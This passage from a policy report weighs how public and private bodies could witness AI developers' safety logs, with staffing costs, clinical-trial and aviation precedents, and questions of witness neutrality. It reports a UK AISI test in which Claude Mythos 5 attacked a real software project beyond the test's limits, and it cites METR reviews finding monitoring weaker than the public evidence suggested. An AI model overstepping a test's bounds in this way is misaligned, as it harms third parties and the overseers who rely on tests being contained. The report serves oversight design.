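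Public log heads partly answer this objection. Anyone could save the heads each week and later confirm that a record Larkmoor produced in court was in the log at the time, so the public would depend less on the witness's honesty. The heads would not reveal what the record contained, though, so the public could learn that only once someone released it.

Anonymized reports give some information but little detail. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Few events meet SB 53's definition of an incident, so the first reports may be nearly empty, and a report covering a single incident would be hard to anonymize. If Cal OES starts asking for the date of discovery, it could make the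 reports more useful by including how many filings arrived late and the usual gap between discovery and filing.

Publishing assessments later would let the public check much more. A developer could agree to publish an assessment and its random value two years after a model's release, or once it had fixed the weaknesses the assessment described. Anyone could then check the text against the countersigned hash. The agreed date would have to come before the developer was allowed to delete the file.

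Some passages might still be too dangerous to publish after two years, and blacking out even one word changes the hash of the whole document. Larkmoor could avoid this problem by hashing each of the assessment's 30 pages separately, with a different random value for each, and combining the results in a hash tree. If it later withheld page 12, it would publish that page's hash in its place. Readers could then confirm that the other 29 pages were original, and Larkmoor couldn't substitute a different page 12 later. An official, a judge or an auditor would still need to read page 12 and decide whether Larkmoor had a good reason to withhold it.

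## How much staff and money would each role take?

For ten developers, one public employee could probably handle either countersigning or receiving quarterly summaries. Reviewing full risk assessments would take about eight specialists, or more than 25 if they repeated the developers' tests. These are estimates, and the review figures depend heavily on how long each assessment takes. California's budget includes a real figure for comparison.

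### What each body has to spend

Cal OES has two positions and $618,000 a year to carry out SB 53, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). The money pays for the channels developers use to send incident reports and internal-use summaries. Governor Newsom proposed the same amount in January. He signed the budget on June 29, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs historic balanced state budget* (2026).

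The legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 didn't include Cal OES's costs. The administration blamed late amendments to the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Those amendments presumably included the one that sent incident reports to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General. Funding for the two positions is slightly less than the $668,000 a year that the same budget gives Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets during evacuations. Cal OES has about 1,900 positions and mostly handles disasters, emergency communications and grants.

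The state Department of Justice, led by the Attorney General, gets eight positions for SB 53. It receives $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. The Department of Technology gets one manager and a one-time $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants. It has to review the law's definitions each year, assess the risks that frontier models pose to the state, and consult researchers and companies, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). California has 11 positions for the whole law, and only two are in the office that receives the filings.

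The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than 140 times what Cal OES has for SB 53, but the money is for very different work, since the institute tests models, does research and gives grants to outside researchers.

The institute's funding also seems fairly secure. The government's 2025 spending plans gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. That money may cover several years, so it can't simply be added to the £66 million. None of it is specifically for countersigning, though a standard for developers' logs might count as a technical standard.

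Figures for the other bodies are older or less specific. In 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some worked on general-purpose models, while others promoted the use of AI in Europe or dealt with different parts of the AI Act. New York's law isn't in force yet, so its office has no record of how much work the filings create.

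### An estimate for ten developers

California budgeted about $309,000 for each SB 53 position at Cal OES and $275,000 for each one at the Department of Justice, presumably including some costs besides salaries. The estimate here uses $300,000 a year per employee and 1,500 hours for the work after holidays, training and meetings, or $200 an hour.

The middle case assumes the following:

- *Countersigning.* Each developer sends a log head every day, so the server signs 3,650 a year. One in 100 causes a problem, such as a failed proof, that takes an employee two hours to sort out. Looking after the server, the keys and the public list takes ten hours a week.
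- *Receiving.* Each developer files a summary every quarter, which makes 40 documents a year. An employee spends two hours on each, mostly checking that the file opens, issuing a receipt and chasing late filings. Keeping the files secure takes 20 hours a week.
- *Reviewing.* Each developer submits four full risk assessments a year. Specialists spend 300 hours on each one: 40 reading it alongside the safety framework, 80 examining raw test output, 20 questioning staff, 120 repeating a sample of the tests and 40 writing up the results.
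- *Endorsing.* This takes half as long again as reviewing, to allow for a second opinion and legal checks.

| Role | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countersigning | 530 hours, 0.4 staff, $110,000 | 593 hours, 0.4 staff, $120,000 | 885 hours, 0.6 staff, $180,000 |
| Receiving | 560 hours, 0.4 staff, $110,000 | 1,120 hours, 0.7 staff, $220,000 | 1,440 hours, 1 employee, $290,000 |
| Reviewing | 2,400 hours, 1.6 staff, $480,000 | 12,000 hours, 8 staff, $2.4 million | 40,000 hours, 27 staff, $8 million |
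| Endorsing | 3,600 hours, 2.4 staff, $720,000 | 18,000 hours, 12 staff, $3.6 million | 60,000 hours, 40 staff, $12 million |

For countersigning, the low case assumes that developers send heads weekly instead of daily, and the high case assumes that five in 100 signatures cause a problem. For receiving, the low case halves the time for each document and for security, while the high case adds eight hours to read each summary. For reviewing, the low case allows 60 hours per assessment, enough to read it and ask questions. The high case allows 1,000 hours, so that specialists can rerun the tests from the beginning. The table leaves out the cost of setting up the systems, the computing power for tests and developers' own staff time.

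The number of signatures hardly affects how much work countersigning takes. Signing daily heads instead of weekly ones requires seven times as many signatures but adds only 63 hours of work a year. Taking on ten more developers would add 73 hours to countersigning and 12,000 hours to reviewing.

A witness service needs at least two people who know how it works, so that one can cover when the other is away. Both would have plenty of time for other duties.

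Technology projects can also cost far more than their planners expect. Cal OES originally expected to replace California's emergency-call system by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. According to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, the state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, and Cal OES now expects to finish in 2030. A signing server is a far smaller project, but this overrun is a good reason to use existing software and keep the service simple.

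Cal OES's two positions look like enough to receive summaries. Even if the staff spent a full day reading each summary, they would have about 1,560 hours left for incident reports and the yearly report to the Legislature. They couldn't review as many full assessments. If each assessment took 300 hours, two people doing nothing else would finish ten a year, or one per developer.

### Why review costs so much more

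In the middle case, staff spend 200 of the 300 hours examining raw output and repeating tests, which requires access to the developer's data and model. Cutting the review to 60 hours saves about $1.9 million a year across ten developers but removes much of the work that could catch a false number.

The people who can do this work are also expensive. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the UK institute has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. A state emergency office might find it harder to do the same. If each reviewer cost $600,000 a year instead of $300,000, the middle case would rise from $2.4 million to $4.8 million.

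AI models could reduce staff hours by reading test output and flagging discrepancies. Someone would still have to check the results, especially if the developer under review had made the model.

In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission, which would have much wider powers than countersigning or receiving safety records would require. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, depending on how many companies it regulated and how it used its powers.

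The commission would review companies' plans for preventing harm and issue yearly certifications. It could also investigate and audit companies, delay some expansions of AI capabilities and issue emergency orders. The estimate includes hiring technical experts, enforcing the rules and extra work for the Department of Justice and the courts. The high case for endorsing, at $12 million, just reaches the bottom of this range, although endorsing would not include the power to delay or stop a company's work.

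Companies would pay for the commission through registration fees, penalties and yearly charges of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A witness service would need much less money. If ten developers split the middle estimate for countersigning equally, each would pay about $12,000 a year.

### What a registry of clinical trials achieved

Medical research has decades of evidence on what happens when a public body dates filings but does little to check them. The US National Library of Medicine has run ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical studies, since 2000. Researchers register a trial and state its primary outcome, the main thing they plan to measure, such as deaths within a year. Many must later add their results. Library staff look for missing information and obvious errors but don't verify the data.

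The site keeps earlier versions of each entry with their dates, so it works somewhat like a log in which Larkmoor records its plan for the break-in test before running it.

Clinical trial registration rose sharply in 2005, when leading medical journals made it a condition of publication. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted 13,153 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in May of that year and 22,714 in October.

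Registry dates made late registration easy to spot. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked up 323 published trials in ClinicalTrials.gov and other registries. They found no registration for 89, and another 45 were registered only after the trial ended. Of the 147 trials registered in time with a clear primary outcome, 46 had a different primary outcome in the published article.

Old versions of a trial's registry entry can reveal changes that the latest version doesn't show. Holst and colleagues (2023) examined the registry histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centers and found that 23% had changed their primary outcome after the trial began. They also compared a random sample of 292 trials with the published papers. Of these, 161 had changed their primary outcome at some point, and the change was disclosed in only two of the papers. In 41 of the 292 trials, the paper matched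 the latest entry, so only the history showed the change.

Researchers can have a legitimate reason to change an outcome, such as finding a better way to measure a disease. The registry shows when they changed it, but a reader still has to judge why.

Finding a discrepancy didn't always lead to a correction. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had planned to report. They found problems in 58 and wrote to the journals about each. The journals published only 23 of the letters.

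DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due on ClinicalTrials.gov under US law, generally within a year of completion. By the time of the study, researchers had submitted results on time for 41% of the trials and late for 23%, and had not submitted them for the other 36%. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

A later audit found a similar problem in government-funded research. In 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers had reported results late or not at all for 37 of them. The NIH had taken little action and continued to fund new work by people who hadn't reported.

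Weak enforcement probably contributed. Congress passed the reporting law in 2007 and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the Food and Drug Administration didn't issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021. By then it had sent dozens of preliminary warnings, and most recipients had responded by supplying the missing information. This suggests that a warning letter can help, although the agency chose whom to warn, and other researchers might have responded differently.

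DeVito and colleagues used public data to measure compliance across thousands of trials, at no cost to the registry. Most AI safety filings are confidential, so outsiders could do little more than count missed log heads. The deadline for trial results, like the one for incident reports, depends on a date that the filer supplies.

Following up on missing documents would still take little staff time. If AI developers were late as often as the researchers in the 2020 study, about 24 of the 40 yearly summaries would miss their deadline. If each late summary took three hours to follow up on, one employee could handle all of them in 72 hours, or about two weeks of work.

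## Is a government body a neutral witness?

A government body is often not neutral. It may have run the test that a record describes, be fighting the developer in court, or have the power to fine it. These conflicts matter less when the body only countersigns hashes, because it can't read the records. It could still refuse to sign or give a false date, so developers should use several witnesses with different interests.

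### When the tester is involved in the incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could attack simulated computer networks when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute's security team noticed the attack on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The attack failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

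The institute investigated an incident that it had helped to cause. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and some of its instructions contained errors. It admitted that its choices had partly enabled the behavior and it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved. It probably would not have volunteered this if it only wanted to protect itself, but outsiders still depend on it for most of the evidence.

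All 122 test runs took place on the institute's systems, so it held the transcripts and the network alerts. When the institute published its report on August 4, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic was still analyzing the incident on August 31. The company and the institute both published longer accounts on October 23, 87 days after the discovery.

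By then, Anthropic had transcripts of the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test. The institute had counted ten such runs, one of them with an OpenAI model, so the figures agree. But if Anthropic's transcripts came from the institute, the match doesn't independently confirm the count.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent. Six people, including the head of the institute's red team, carried out its own technical investigation, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). GitHub, which hosted the software project, presumably has its own dated records of what the model did there. The institute and GitHub removed what the model had left behind, which was sensible but also took evidence out of public view.

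The institute's published summary gives the date it discovered the incident but not the date it told Anthropic. Suppose the two later disagreed about whether Anthropic knew on July 28 or August 3. If Anthropic had logged a note when it heard, and the institute was the log's only witness, the note's official date would come from the institute, which is a party to the dispute.

A witness that sees only log heads doesn't know which entries concern it, so it can't step aside from them as a judge with a conflict of interest can, nor can it block a single embarrassing record. It could refuse to sign the whole log that week, but the gap would be visible. Every log therefore needs at least one other witness at all times. The institute should also log its own incident records and have someone else countersign them.

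Private testers can have the same conflict. The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September happened in tests that a single outside partner had built. A witness can preserve network logs only if someone collected them, and in a letter about the first three incidents, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

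### When the government is the developer's opponent

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how badly relations between a government and a developer can deteriorate. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep suspect suppliers out of sensitive systems.

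The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

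On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

CAISI is in the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, and a dispute with one department doesn't have to end cooperation with the others. Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside auditing the same month it lost the appeal. But both departments answer to the same president, and a court has found that the government punished a developer for its speech. So a developer could reasonably ask what a hostile government might do as its witness.

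Suppose Larkmoor refuses to let the military use Heron, and an official tells CAISI to stop countersigning Larkmoor's log heads. CAISI can't change the Heron assessment or forge Larkmoor's signature. But CAISI's public list would show several missed weeks, as though Larkmoor had sent nothing. Larkmoor could produce its own copies of the requests but might have trouble proving when it sent them. If a second witness had signed heads on those days, readers would know that Larkmoor had kept its log going and could ask CAISI why it had stopped signing.

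A government can also be too friendly to a developer. If the military relied on Heron, officials might prefer not to find out that its safety assessment was late. A witness that wanted to help Larkmoor could backdate a countersignature, which would be more damaging than refusing to sign because it would leave no visible gap in the record. Requiring signatures from several witnesses would guard against this.

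### When the recipient can punish the sender

The EU AI Office receives incident reports, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine the developers that send them. Developers' staff who know this may write less, or ask a lawyer to remove anything that sounds like an admission. US aviation has dealt with a similar problem for 50 years by having one agency receive voluntary safety reports and another enforce the rules.

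On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn other pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to receive and analyze the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in 1976.

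The system has several protections:

- NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.
- The FAA can't use the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the system doesn't cover.
- The FAA also waives the penalty for some violations if the person reported them to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation occurred.

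To claim the waiver, a pilot has to prove the date of the report. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that identifies the sender and returns it, keeping no copy. A pilot facing a penalty can show the strip to the FAA, which then learns that the pilot reported on time without receiving the pilot's account from NASA.

An AI agency could copy this arrangement. If Larkmoor told a neutral body about Heron's alarm trick within ten days of finding it, the body could return a signed receipt, which Larkmoor could later show to a regulator when asking for a lower penalty. The FAA's ten days run from the violation, or from when the person knew or should have known about it. The words "should have known" would make it harder for Larkmoor to extend the deadline by delaying its investigation.

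NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes to a body they trust, but weaker evidence that separating the recipient from the enforcer increased reporting, because the penalty waiver also gives people a reason to report. The FAA's own program also ended too soon to allow a useful comparison.

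The data have well-known limits because reporting is voluntary, NASA doesn't verify most accounts, and pilots who think the FAA noticed a mistake have more reason to report it. The number of reports therefore doesn't measure how common a problem is, though it gives a rough minimum. Analysts read every report but fully process only some of them for the public database.

The database is also a poor source of exact dates. NASA generally publishes only the month and a six-hour range for the time of day, to protect the people who file reports. Researchers can still study why pilots misread an approach, but the hospital's lawyers couldn't use such a record to find out whether Larkmoor knew about a problem before March 16.

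Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. One pilot is difficult to identify among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies make the most advanced models, and a detailed account could easily reveal which one it was. Aviation reports also come mostly from individuals, whereas a company that could avoid a fine by reporting its own mistake might treat the waiver as a routine legal tool.

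The protection covers the report to NASA, but investigators can still use an airline's maintenance records and cockpit recordings. AI rules could make the same distinction. A voluntary account of a near miss might get protection, but the March assessment of Heron should remain available to regulators and courts. Otherwise, Larkmoor could protect any awkward record by sending it to the neutral body.

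Even if the witness is neutral and can't punish anyone, Larkmoor's staff will still have reasons to be cautious about what they write. They will know that they can't quietly rewrite a countersigned note and that a court may demand it, so some may make a phone call instead. A developer could reduce this temptation by letting staff log tentative findings and correct them openly, but it would also need to require them to write down important safety decisions.

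### Would a signature make a developer look safer than it is?

Some critics will worry instead that the public body and the developer are too close. The UK institute describes itself as a "trusted testing partner", and it needs developers' cooperation to do its main job. It had difficulty getting that cooperation in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed it.

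Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. The timing doesn't show that the July incident was the reason. But a countersignature from an institute trying to regain access could look like approval.

The usual reply is that a narrow countersignature covers too little to mislead anyone. If a record turns out to be false or a model dangerous, an honest witness doesn't have to withdraw its countersignature.

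This is a good answer to the worry that the witness will make a false statement, but readers can still misunderstand a true one. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't endorse the studies it lists. *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies* (Turner, 2017) describes businesses that used their listings to market unproven stem-cell treatments to paying patients. The registry now warns that a listing doesn't mean the government has evaluated the study.

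A witness could discourage this kind of marketing by signing for every developer that meets its technical standard, including those with poor safety records, so that its signature would not be an honor. The witness should also avoid certificates, badges and logos, and support the no-approval rule with a plain warning beside each entry on its public list.

This approach conflicts somewhat with using a public list of participants to press other developers to join, because that pressure also encourages participants to advertise their countersignatures. A law requiring every developer to take part would avoid the problem, since companies would gain little by advertising something compulsory.

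### What can a private reviewer add?

A private reviewer can judge the content of a record without a government's conflicts. In October 2026, the nonprofit METR did this for part of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used the company's internal version of the report to assess Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions.

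Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review couldn't establish that the models were safe. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the report, so they couldn't compare it with the raw test results or check when staff had obtained them. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after receiving its comments.

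METR's access has since improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto.

Anthropic still has some control over what the public sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of that material.

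Better access also didn't settle every question about timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July 15 models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A timestamp could show what Anthropic had written by July 15, but deciding whether the models had crossed the threshold by then requires judging their abilities.

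Reviewers can sometimes help preserve different versions of a record. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published the differences between its two reviews. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version, and promised a new review if any changes affected its opinion. METR (2026) had also received five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report. If METR published a hash of each version when it received it, others could later check which version METR had reviewed.

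Private reviewers can have conflicts too. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, but they still need its permission to see anything. METR's agreement to investigate the July and September incidents initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic had to agree to any extension. Accenture, another evaluator, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to businesses. A witness should disclose a tie like that even if it signs only hashes.

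Relying on one respected reviewer for everything would also be a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and the UK institute intends to have it review the July test. If METR missed something in one of these reviews and a later investigation examined the mistake, METR, like the institute, would have its own work on record.

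### Which mix of witnesses would work best?

The remedies address different conflicts:

| Remedy | Tester involved in the incident | Government in dispute with the developer | Recipient that can punish the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses in different countries | Helps | Helps, unless the governments act together | Little effect |
| Public and private witnesses | Helps | Helps, if the private witness is hard to pressure | Little effect |
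| Recipient with no enforcement role | Little effect | Little effect if it belongs to the same government | Helps with voluntary reports |

Foreign witnesses protect a developer from its own government. If CAISI stopped signing Larkmoor's log heads, the UK institute could continue. But allied governments often cooperate on security, so signatures from CAISI and the UK institute might be less independent than they look. A witness in a country with no major AI developer might have less at stake. Courts can check a foreign signature as easily as a domestic one, but they may also want evidence about the witness's clock, which could be slower to get from abroad.

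Private witnesses are useful when several governments have the same interest, for example in protecting a developer that supplies all their armies. But they can be easier to pressure than public bodies. A small nonprofit might depend on one donor, or on access that the developer could withdraw, and it might close long before anyone needs its records. Public bodies are more likely to have a successor that takes over their files.

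Suppose Larkmoor's readers require signatures from three of five witnesses: CAISI, the UK institute, a university in a third country, a network company and a nonprofit. CAISI and the UK institute couldn't give a head a false date or block an honest one, even together. If the EU AI Office replaced the university, the three public bodies could do both by acting together. With this threshold, no more than two witnesses should answer to the same government, depend on the same funder or belong to the same close alliance.

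That rule protects the dates but doesn't make the records more candid. For that, developers would need to be able to send voluntary reports to a body that isn't an enforcer. That body should be separate from the enforcer in practice, with its own staff and files and a legal limit on what it can pass on. It doesn't need a completely separate budget, since the FAA pays for NASA's reporting system, but pilots have to believe that this funding doesn't entitle the FAA to their names.
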